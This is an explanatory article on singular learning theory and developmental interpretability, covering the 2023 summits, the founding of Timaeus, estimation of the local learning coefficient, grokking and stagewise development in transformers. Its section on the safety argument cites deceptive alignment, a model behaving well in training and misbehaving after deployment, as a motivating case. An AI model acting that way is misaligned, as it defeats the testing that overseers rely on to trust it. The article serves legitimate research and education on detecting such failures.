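# Workshops, summits and fellowships for a safety-oriented science of deep learning

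## What deep learning science is and why safety researchers wanted a community for it

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI systems, including language models. It produces neural networks, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them in a large network. Training starts with random parameters and changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the loss. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of those examples. Engineers choose the data, architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting program, and in general nobody can explain from the finished parameters why a network behaves as it does.

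Deep learning science uses theory and controlled experiments to study why trained neural networks behave as they do. Academic researchers have worked on it for decades. Since 2023, a small group of AI safety researchers has tried to build another community around it through summits, fellowships, a conference series and workshops at the main machine-learning conferences. They are concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want, and they think solving it requires a science of how networks learn.

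### Training dynamics and generalization

Training dynamics are the changes in a network's parameters, internal structure and behavior during training. Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs outside its training data. A small experiment on addition shows both.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, to add modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but only by memorizing the answers, so it still did badly on the others. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a late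 jump known as grokking.

The researchers then analyzed the trained network and found that it had learned to place each number on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles. It used five circles, each turning at a different frequency. Deleting those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly. The researchers then looked for this mechanism at earlier stages of training and found that it had been growing throughout the long plateau. The jump in test accuracy came later, while weight decay, a constant pressure toward small parameters, was removing the memorized answers.

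So the training dynamics held information about generalization that the accuracy figures did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of such hidden measures of progress, but notes that researchers typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and apply them backward. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump, but the task that matters for safety is forecasting it in a network whose final algorithm nobody knows, which is harder.

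### The safety argument

With addition, anyone can check all 12,769 sums to see whether the network has memorized the answers or learned to add. A language model can't be checked this exhaustively, because it is used in situations that no test set contains.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case at length, starting from the observation that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data. Fine-tuning continues training on selected examples of good behavior, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains on people's preferences between answers. Jesse Hoogland, of the research nonprofit Timaeus, went further in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, saying that every alignment technique in practical use is an existing deep learning technique with different data.

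On this account, the data determine which internal structures form in the network, and those structures determine how it behaves on new inputs. Engineers control only the data, and their control can fail at either step. Two networks can reach the same loss with different internal structures, and can behave identically on every training input yet differently in use. Hoogland's example of this difference in use is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well throughout training and misbehaves after deployment. A deceptive model and an honest one can pass the same test, so telling them apart requires either finding out which structure formed or understanding data and optimization well enough to predict it. If training determines what a model becomes, understanding training could show when good behavior in tests will carry over to use.

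Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, made the worry more precise in conversation with Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Some patterns in data are deep, meaning they explain a great many examples. Arithmetic is one, and planning may be another. The preferences that developers add late in training may be shallower. If deep patterns leave sturdier structures in the network, a large change of circumstances could break the good behavior and leave the abilities intact. Murfet thought this view of the problem was sensible and well grounded, but he left it to theory to study whether deeper patterns really do leave sturdier structures.

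Theory may still not be the answer. Machine learning has come this far with almost none, and trial and error may be enough for alignment too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of the steam engine. Tinkerers built it, but boilers exploded as pressures rose, and they argue that safety at the extremes came to require thermodynamics. The history seems less one-sided. In Hoogland's telling, a boiler explosion at Norwich in 1817 killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Engineers could adopt these measures decades before anyone had the theory. The analogy works better for systems pushed far beyond tested conditions, as these researchers expect AI to be.

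Others doubt that a sufficient theory is possible. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept much of this doubt. They argue that interpretability has found real structure in large models, but that the degree of understanding safety requires may still be out of reach, which leaves a case for trying without any promise of success. Academic theorists have since made a similar case. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list safety among their reasons for wanting a theory, arguing that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

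### Singular learning theory

The mathematics that first drew this group together was singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed with students and collaborators over more than two decades. Unlike SGD, which adjusts a single setting of the parameters to reduce the loss, a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting and revises these probabilities as data arrive. The revised probabilities form the posterior.

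Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different functions, but neural networks violate this assumption. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving the weights that lead out gives exactly the same outputs. Models of this kind are called "singular", and the directions in which parameters can move without changing the function are called degeneracies. Some degeneracies, like this one, exist at every parameter setting, but the interesting ones differ from solution to solution. Singular learning theory (SLT) relates them to which solutions a Bayesian learner ends up with and how well those solutions generalize.

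Its measure of degeneracy is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take a point where the loss is at a local minimum, allow a small tolerance ε, and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

(in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor). The exponent λ is the LLC.

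Two losses with a single parameter w make this concrete. Both have their minimum at w = 0.

- If the loss is w², it stays within ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε. The good region has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, w may range between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

At ε = 0.0001 the good regions are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. At ε = 0.00000001 they are 0.0002 and 0.02 wide, so the second region is now a hundred times as wide as the first, up from ten times. A lower λ means that more parameter settings are nearly as good as the best one, so the parameters don't have to be specified as precisely. In this sense the solution is simpler. Lau and colleagues describe this in terms of information, with about λ more bits needed to halve an already small error.

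With many parameters, each direction in which the loss rises like w² adds 1/2 to λ. Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter, λ is 5. If it uses only eight of the parameters, λ is 4. The LLC is therefore somewhat like half the number of parameters that affect the loss, although this doesn't hold at more complicated minima. Researchers cannot compute the LLC exactly for most real networks, so they estimate it by sampling parameter settings near the trained one, with a bias toward low loss. They measure how far the average loss at these settings exceeds the loss at the trained setting, then multiply the difference by n/ln n, where n is the number of data samples. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the sampling takes many passes through the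 data to settle. Murfet told Filan that in language models he trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute value.

The LLC is also part of the theory's explanation of why large networks generalize. In classical theory, a model's expected error on new data exceeds the best achievable error by about half the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, so a network with a billion parameters should perform very badly unless it is trained on vastly more than a billion examples. In SLT, λ replaces half the number of parameters in this formula and can be far smaller.

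What a Bayesian learner does with two rival solutions depends on their free energy. This is the negative logarithm of the weight that the posterior gives to a region of parameter space, and for large n it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss at the best point in the region. The region with the lower free energy has more of the probability. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly.

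Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and a λ lower by 20. With n samples, the higher loss adds 0.01n to its relative free energy, and the lower λ subtracts 20 ln n. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n < 20 ln n, which holds up to about 19,800 samples.

| Samples (n) | Cost of the higher loss (0.01n) | Saving from the lower λ (20 ln n) | Solution with more posterior probability |
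|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | About equal |
| 40,000 | 400 | 212 | Complex |

Free energy is a logarithm, so small differences in it mean large differences in probability. On these figures, at 19,000 samples the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 20,500 they are about 600 to 1 against it. In SLT, such a switch of the posterior from one region to another is called a phase transition. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which Murfet mentioned were big enough to matter in one toy model, so the exact crossing point is less reliable than the pattern.

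Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues read this trade-off as a warning. The complex solution may be the behavior that the developers intend, and the simple one a shortcut that matches it on most examples. In that case, even if the data specify the intended behavior perfectly, so that it alone has the lowest loss, a Bayesian learner with too little data will settle on the shortcut.

All of this applies to Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by SGD, and critics of the program soon raised this difference. Grokking is a case where the difference matters. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied small two-layer networks that learn modular addition. On their account, the memorizing solution has a higher LLC than the generalizing one, and both fit the training data almost perfectly. With the dataset fixed,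 the free energy formula therefore favors the generalizing solution throughout training. It doesn't explain why SGD keeps a network at the memorizing solution for thousands of steps. Cullen and colleagues therefore use SLT to rank the solutions and treat the timing of the move as a separate question about optimization. Their estimates of the LLC during training did track the onset of generalization.

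In other cases, SGD has followed the Bayesian order more closely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a simple solution with a low LLC, then moved to a more complex and more accurate one, as the posterior would with growing n. However, no theorem equates training steps with data samples, and Murfet thought researchers still knew little about which solutions SGD favors. The proposal to study networks through the stages of their training, which became developmental interpretability in 2023, was a bet that SGD would resemble Bayesian learning often enough to be useful.

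### Two communities before 2023

The people best placed to test that bet belonged to two groups that wrote for different readers.

Academic theorists of deep learning formed the older group, and their work was not organized around alignment. Many had trained in statistical physics, which studies how large-scale behavior arises from vast numbers of interacting parts. Simon and colleagues trace this line of research to 1980s work by John Hopfield, Daniel Amit, Elizabeth Gardner and others, who calculated the typical behavior of simple learning systems. Classical learning theory, which developed over the same period, instead sought guarantees, and these fitted simple models much better than deep networks. As networks grew, theorists turned to cases they could solve, such as networks of infinite width or networks without nonlinear parts, and to regularities they could measure. Some of this work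 proved useful in practice, and by 2022 one line of theory let engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. The physics branch holds its own meetings at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, the Aspen Center and the Les Houches school, and the statistical branch has gathered around the Simons Institute.

Alignment researchers did much of their publishing on the web. Their main venue was the AI Alignment Forum, which opened under that name in October 2018 as a hub where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join in, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a survey of alignment writing, found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel, and that researchers spread their ideas across different media to exchange them faster. As a result,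 young researchers found the field opaque and hard to enter. Work that appeared only on a forum was also unlikely to reach physicists or mathematicians who did not already read that forum.

The two groups sometimes worked together. Of the five researchers on the grokking study, three had no institution and two were at Berkeley. But SLT belonged to neither group. When Murfet took it up, the only people working on it were Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, most of them in Japan. Murfet recalled the field as deep, beautiful and somewhat neglected. Applying SLT to alignment required algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, practical experience of training networks and some familiarity with the alignment literature, and hardly anyone had all four.

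The organizers used three kinds of venue. A summit brings people from separate fields together for a week or two to learn each other's terminology and choose problems. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced the first summit on SLT and alignment as a week of tutorials followed by a week of research talks, free to anyone who registered. A conference workshop, usually a single day attached to a large meeting such as NeurIPS or ICML, lets people present early work to established researchers already attending, with lighter review than the main program. In a fellowship stream, one mentor or mentoring team within a larger program supervises newcomers' research for a fixed term, which makes it possible for a field with few professors to train people.

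## 2023: the Berkeley summit and the meetings that followed

### How SLT reached alignment researchers

Murfet came to SLT from pure mathematics. He had spent decades on algebraic geometry, with some work in string theory and logic, and had followed deep learning mostly as a spectator. That changed with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on scaling laws, which showed that networks' errors fall predictably as data and model size grow. Murfet told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that these results made him suspect there was deep scientific content behind the engineering. Looking for a way to study it with the tools he had, he opened Watanabe's textbook *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. At first he thought it couldn't possibly be true, and he put the book away for a time before coming back to it.

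In Melbourne, Murfet worked through SLT with a few students and in a seminar at metauni, an online learning community he had founded. Then Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, wrote to ask what SLT could say about alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. The alignment writing that made most sense to him as a mathematician, such as Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's, seemed to have little connection to statistical learning.

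He changed his mind as he read more about the alignment problem, because he already believed that AI would keep improving with scale. His reasons were also personal, since he did mathematics to add to collective human understanding of the world, and this made less sense to him if a machine would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents. By mid-2023 he had sketched an "SLT for Alignment Plan" at metauni. SLT describes learning as a series of phases, and he proposed using these phases to follow how structure develops in a network, much as developmental biologists follow an embryo.

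Jesse Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology company before he turned to AI safety. In the winter of 2022–23 he joined MATS, a mentorship program for new alignment researchers, in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. According to MATS's profile *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested during this time in how AI systems develop during training, which led him to help organize the summit.

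Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel introduced SLT to alignment readers through *Singular Learning Theory*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that included an interview with Murfet. Filan recalled Hoogland telling him about a "weird math theory" at a conference, and answering that Hoogland should follow his dreams. It seemed to Filan that at some point in 2023 everyone was talking about SLT.

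### The summit

The organizers wanted alignment researchers to learn singular learning theory, start collaborating with people who already knew it, and use it to build tools. Their announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, divided the program according to these goals.

The first week was a primer for anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree. Its lectures covered thermodynamics, algebraic geometry, SLT and catastrophe theory, which is the study of how smooth changes in a system's conditions can cause sudden jumps in its state. Other sessions covered experiments and introduced alignment to newcomers from mathematics. Benjamin Gerraty's slides, *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), are from the third day. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into understandable parts, as Nanda and colleagues did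 with a network trained on modular addition.

Liam Carroll, who had recently completed a master's thesis on the subject, wrote *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023) as a companion to the primer, with Murfet as his supervisor and editor. It assumed only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus. Carroll noted that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their implications for modern deep learning and alignment were "still speculative".

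In the second week, participants met in Berkeley to study in depth the toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2022. These very small networks compress several input features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. A network whose narrow layer holds only two numbers can still store five features, provided that few are active at once, by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon. The features then interfere with one another somewhat. Superposition is a serious obstacle to interpretability because one neuron can help represent many things. The toy models were also small enough to analyze by hand with algebraic geometry, so participants could apply the first week's mathematics to a problem that alignment researchers already cared about. The schedule left time for research talks and open discussion, and a weekend for a hackathon to build new tools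 based on SLT.

The announced speakers were Murfet, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, the statistician Susan Wei, and Shaowei Lin, who had written a doctoral thesis on SLT in the United States. Watanabe gave the keynote. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, according to the organizers' later funding application on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Filan took a week off to watch the lectures and can be heard asking basic questions in the recordings.

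The notices differ on the format of the first week and the closing date. The announcement first placed both weeks in Berkeley, but the organizers amended it to a virtual week on 19–23 June and an in-person part from 24 June to 2 July. Lin, writing two days before the opening, gave the last day as 1 July, a day earlier, and described the tutorials as a live stream from the Topos Institute in Berkeley. The two accounts of the first week would both be right if the lecturers spoke at Topos to a mostly online audience.

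### The agenda

On 12 July, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, 2023) set out the research program that came out of the summit. Stan van Wingerden had trained as a physicist and been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.

Most mechanistic interpretability starts from the finished network. The agenda proposed instead to follow training and interpret each structure as it formed. This would be manageable if structures formed in distinct steps, and the working hypothesis was that enough of them form in phase transitions to organize the whole study around those transitions. Researchers would detect a transition, locate it in a subset of the parameters and work out what the new structure does, given what the network had already learned. Safety evaluators could use this to decide when and where to look. In the best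 case, they could prevent a dangerous capability or a misaligned value from forming, or stop the training run if they saw one forming.

There was already some evidence of sudden changes. Olsson and colleagues had found that language models abruptly acquire induction heads, components that detect when a piece of text has occurred before and predict that it will continue in the same way. Others had reported stepwise learning in vision models and in the chess program AlphaZero.

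The agenda also included an argument from physics that transitions should be easy to find and similar across networks. When cooling iron becomes a magnet, some measurable quantities rise sharply near the critical temperature, and very different materials follow the same laws there. This argument was loose because it relied on properties of second-order transitions like this one. A first-order transition, such as water boiling, is a sudden switch between two separate states and need not show either property. The posterior's switch from one solution to another is usually first-order, as a member of the group later acknowledged. Carroll's introduction does demonstrate both kinds of transition in small networks, and *Towards Developmental Interpretability* listed the connection with physics among its open questions.

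A larger gap lay between SLT's Bayesian learner and a training run, in which a single point moves through parameter space. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* admitted that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle. It still conjectured that most of the sudden changes reported in training were phase transitions in the sense of SLT, because the geometry of the loss shapes both Bayesian learning and training.

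The conjecture became easier to test in the autumn, when a reader challenged it in the comments on the founding notice of Timaeus. The reader thought that a sudden drop in the loss could come from the way several components learn together, without a Bayesian transition. The reply first distinguished two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, the training run lingers near one solution, A, and then moves to a better one, B. A Bayesian transition, the kind described by SLT, is a switch of the posterior from A to B. The main requirement for a Bayesian transition to accompany a dynamical one is that B have a higher LLC than A.

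B has the lower loss, so under the free energy formula the posterior would favor it from the start if its LLC were equal or lower, and there would be no switch. Researchers could therefore compare LLC estimates from before and after a sudden change in training. A rise is evidence that a matching Bayesian transition exists, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism caused the change in training. The reply conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions outside toy models.

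### What would have refuted it

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* listed four ways in which the program could fail:

- Transitions might be too infrequent. Large structures such as induction heads would form suddenly, but nearly everything else would build up gradually.
- They might be too frequent, occurring almost constantly somewhere in the network, with no good way to pick out the important ones.
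- They might be too large. If each one involved most of the network, researchers would have to reinterpret the whole model every time.
- They might be too isolated, so that understanding each structure would not add up to an understanding of the finished model.

The third possibility worried the group less, because other researchers had found that networks can learn well even when training is restricted to changing the parameters in a few directions. The group had less evidence about the other possibilities. It planned six months of checks, starting with the toy models and induction heads and then moving to a range of networks in which earlier work had identified structures. In each case, the researchers would save copies of the network around every transition, interpret those copies, and compare the results with what they found at the end of training.

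Publishing a list of failure criteria was unusually open for a new research program, but the list did not specify what fraction of structures would be too small or how many transitions would be too many. A clear success or a clear collapse would be easy to recognize, but the verdict on anything in between would depend on who assessed it. The group itself made the first assessment, in February 2024. It was favorable, though by then the group was describing "developmental stages" that need not be sudden.

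### Amsterdam and Melbourne

The next meeting was narrower than the summit, which had been a broad introduction. It was held at the University of Amsterdam from 18 to 21 September and centered on the new paper by Lau and colleagues on estimating the LLC. The program, University of Amsterdam's *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions* (2023), was planned for a mixed audience, and the first day covered background from machine learning, statistics and geometry. The mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur gave several of the main lectures. On the second day he lectured on the free energy formula and phase transitions, and on the third Zach Furman and van Wingerden explained how to estimate the LLC in practice. The last day included small groups in which participants worked on their own estimators and went through the assumptions behind the proofs.

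Some of the questions planned for those groups concerned the foundations of SLT. Watanabe's theory requires the loss to be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Many modern networks use a unit called ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its sharp corner at zero breaks that condition, so the theory as Watanabe proved it doesn't strictly apply to those networks. Another question was whether SLT can help explain generalization when the data change. This question may matter more for alignment, since the theory's formula for expected error covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data.

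The Melbourne hackathon followed on 7–8 October, organized with the local groups AI Safety Melbourne and Responsible AI Development. There, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob returned to modular addition. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* estimates the LLC of networks that add modulo various primes p, and compares them with networks trained on tables of random answers, which a network can only memorize.

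In the networks that had learned to add, the estimate grew roughly in proportion to p. In the memorizing networks it grew roughly with p², in line with the number of answers to store. Both growth rates match theory, and for the addition networks the estimates were within a factor of two of the predicted values. During training, the estimate also tracked the change from memorizing to generalizing, even though it was computed from the training data alone. The networks had between about 500 and 8,000 neurons, far more than the 2 and 12 in earlier comparisons with theory. However, Panickssery and Vaintrob noted that the results were cleanest for small p, and that the agreement may not carry over to other tasks because addition is so symmetrical.

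### Timaeus and the Oxford conference

By this time the organizers had founded an institution, Timaeus. They had begun planning it in June, the month the summit opened, and in August they received the money for the six-month test through Manifund. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* names Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch as the funders. Timaeus announced itself on 22 October and gave the size of the grant as $142,000. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS months earlier, was now both a funder and an adviser.

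Hoogland became executive director, van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel took charge of strategy and outreach. Murfet stayed at the University of Melbourne, where his research group worked closely with Timaeus. The new organization had no central office and worked mostly through online seminars and a Discord server, but its members met regularly in person.

Timaeus said it held so many events because AI safety had plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them, and recruiting established scientists was the quickest way to get more. SLT offered these scientists problems in terms they already knew. The founding notice listed among its collaborators a statistician in Melbourne, a mathematician in Amsterdam, a mathematical physicist working in Madrid and Bucharest, a neuroscientist at Brown University, and several independent safety researchers.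 In the EA Forum version, Timaeus also mentioned plans for a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at the University of Melbourne.

The Oxford conference, from 5 to 12 November, was the most ambitious attempt that year to reach such people. It took place at Wytham Abbey, a historic house outside the city, with free lodging and food, and all the places were filled. Van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, told applicants that they did not need to have mastered the algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and physics that the program would use, or to accept the arguments about AI risk. The organizers said they considered superintelligent AI a serious danger, but they welcomed anyone who wanted to learn or contribute "on their own terms".

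Timaeus reported the following February that academics had come from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. After the seven-day conference, senior researchers stayed for a two-day program on long-term open problems in one part of the agenda. This was a different kind of recruitment from the summit's, since a professor is unlikely to change fields after a week of lectures but may start working on an open problem.

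Murfet told Filan about an idea that came out of a meeting at Wytham, where he talked with specialists in linear logic, a formal system he had once worked on himself. He developed the idea with his student Will Troiani. Some alignment researchers had reasoned that training might favor programs with short descriptions, and had drawn worrying conclusions about which programs those would be. Murfet and Troiani considered a learner choosing among programs for a slightly unreliable computer. In this setting, the Bayesian posterior gives some preference to programs that tolerate errors, even if they are longer, because a short program is of little use if one error ruins it. The result concerns idealized computers. Murfet thought neural networks might have a similar bias, since some contain backup components that take over when others fail, but he called this speculation.

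### The worry about speeding up AI

The organizers recognized from the start that any success in the program carried a risk. A theory of how data and architecture produce a network's abilities might help people build more capable networks, and so bring forward the dangers the group wanted to prevent. In the Manifund application, the organizers judged this risk to be quite low for the next year but were less confident about the longer term. They declined to describe how the harm might occur, and requested funding for a fellowship to assess it confidentially.

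The founding notice raised a second concern, that scientists recruited to work on alignment might end up advancing AI in general. Timaeus answered that scientists were already becoming interested without its help, so the open questions were when they would start contributing and what they would work on. This answer is fair for scientists as a whole but less convincing for the mathematicians Timaeus was approaching, few of whom would otherwise have been thinking about neural networks that year.

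One reader thought publishing by default was risky and asked whether Timaeus would instead withhold work by default, while another favored a strong presumption in favor of publishing this kind of work. Timaeus replied that it decided project by project and saw no significant risk in its current projects. It had also promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the problem in place by the end of its first research sprint. The February 2024 progress report covers papers, talks and events in detail but doesn't mention any such forms.

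Murfet explained the reasoning most fully to Filan in 2024. He thought the risk depended on what is holding AI back. If more computing power and data are enough to reach dangerous systems, theory adds little to the danger and may be badly needed for alignment. If progress will stall without a real insight into how networks learn, SLT could supply that insight. He thought the evidence favored the first case, since AI had advanced with essentially no theory. But he admitted he had no systematic way of weighing the two, and that a single theoretical advance could make his answer look foolish within six months. If AI did plateau and theory looked likely to restart progress, he said, the group would have to reconsider.

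## 2023 and 2024: what the first research showed and what critics said

The six months of checks planned in July 2023 depended on estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) reliably in real networks, because researchers had no other way to compare a training run with singular learning theory (SLT). They also had to find out whether changes in the estimate were meaningful. Murfet's group in Melbourne, Timaeus and several independent researchers worked on both problems in four papers between August 2023 and February 2024.

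### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

Nobody can directly measure the volume that defines the LLC in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues adapted a method that Watanabe had published in 2013, which recovers the coefficient from an average loss:

1. Start at the trained parameters, w*, and record the loss there.
2. Take a small step made up of three parts: a push downhill on a random batch of the data, with a strength proportional to n/ln n (n is the number of training examples); a pull back toward w*; and random noise.
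3. Repeat this many times, recording the loss at each step, and discard the early steps, before the sampler has settled.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by n/ln n.

The noise repeatedly moves the parameters away from their trained values, and the gradient steps counteract the changes that raise the loss. If many directions leave the loss almost unchanged, the noise raises the loss only slightly and the estimate stays low.

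The one-parameter losses w² and w⁴ have LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4, and they show why the last step gives the right number. With 10,000 examples, n/ln n is about 1,086. An ideal sampler, without the pull toward w*, would find an average loss of about 0.00046 on w² and 0.00023 on w⁴. Multiplying by 1,086 gives 0.50 and 0.25.

The practical version replaces a hard boundary around the solution with a pull toward w*, and Lau and colleagues could only conjecture that a suitable pull leaves the answer unchanged. The method also uses small batches, so that each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, but this removes the guarantee that the sampler draws from the right distribution. The method therefore needed testing against known answers, which Lau and colleagues had at first recovered only in models with two parameters.

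In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) ran a much larger test on deep linear networks. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so a single matrix could replace the whole network. The geometry of its loss is still complicated, but the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived exact learning coefficients for it. Furman and Lau generated random networks of many shapes, with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values. The estimates still matched when they let SGD find the solution first.

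Furman and Lau also tried a small nonlinear network, with ten inputs and two layers of 20 neurons. The exact value for this network is unknown, so they compared the method's estimates with those of a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. The two agreed on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that using small batches does little harm to the estimates in that network, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate in large nonlinear networks. Furman and Lau thought that question couldn't be answered until mathematicians can derive exact values for such networks.

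Researchers can still compare similar networks without exact values. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, a standard image classifier, changing one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) each gave a lower LLC and higher accuracy on new images. In most of these runs the training loss had reached zero, so it could not have been used to tell them apart.

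### Polygons in a toy model

The second paper, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), returned to the toy model that participants had studied in Berkeley. It used a version with six inputs and a narrow layer of two numbers. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the main solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The polygon is a hexagon when the model represents all six inputs and a pentagon when it leaves one out.

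Chen and colleagues could calculate the properties of both solutions exactly. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The sixth arrow adds two coordinates and one other parameter, so the hexagon has three more fixed parameters than the pentagon, each of which adds 1/2 to the LLC.

The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior on ten datasets of each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is a strong result because the formula is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so agreement at 600 was not guaranteed. Below 400 samples, their classification of the solutions became unreliable, so the comparison there means little.

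Chen and colleagues then trained the same model by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-sided solution. The loss stayed on plateaus, each near a known solution, and dropped suddenly between them. The estimated LLC rose at each drop. They proposed that such jumps in neural network training have a matching switch in the Bayesian posterior, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for those two.

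The switch from pentagon to hexagon, which they had clearly confirmed in the posterior, never appeared in their SGD runs. They thought the switch might be possible in SGD but very unlikely at any given step. The same solutions mattered in both kinds of learning, but the order in which the posterior visits them was not enough to predict what SGD would do.

### From phase transitions to developmental stages

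In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar changes in two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and did linear regression. Its input was a series of example pairs that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and it had to work out the rule and apply it to a new case. Using information in the input this way, without changing the parameters, is called in-context learning.

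The researchers saved copies of each model during training, estimated the LLC of each copy and smoothed the resulting curve. They marked a boundary between developmental stages wherever the curve leveled off. They then used other measurements to look for changes in the model's structure and behavior within each stage. The boundaries came from the LLC alone, so the other measurements were an independent test of them.

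| Model | Stage | Training steps | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and begins to use word position |
| Language | 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Components that look back at the previous token form; LLC falls |
| Language | 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; in-context learning appears |
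| Language | 5 | After 17,000 | None |
| Regression | 1 | 0–1,000 | Makes the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; LLC falls |
| Regression | 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline continues; LLC falls further |
| Regression | 5 | After 320,000 | None |

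Eight of the ten stages matched a change that the researchers could interpret. Training runs from other random starting points divided into similar stages. In the language model, the parts that would later form the induction heads began to work together during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of it. An evaluator who wanted early warning of a new ability would look for a precursor like this, but the researchers found this one by working backward from the finished heads.

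The third and fourth stages of the regression model's training matter most for safety. The model kept improving on typical inputs, so anyone watching the ordinary loss would have thought training was going well. Meanwhile, it was getting worse at in-context learning on inputs larger than usual. Many weights in its normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, fell to zero at the same time. The researchers could detect a change using the LLC, but they needed task-specific measurements to discover the loss of robustness.

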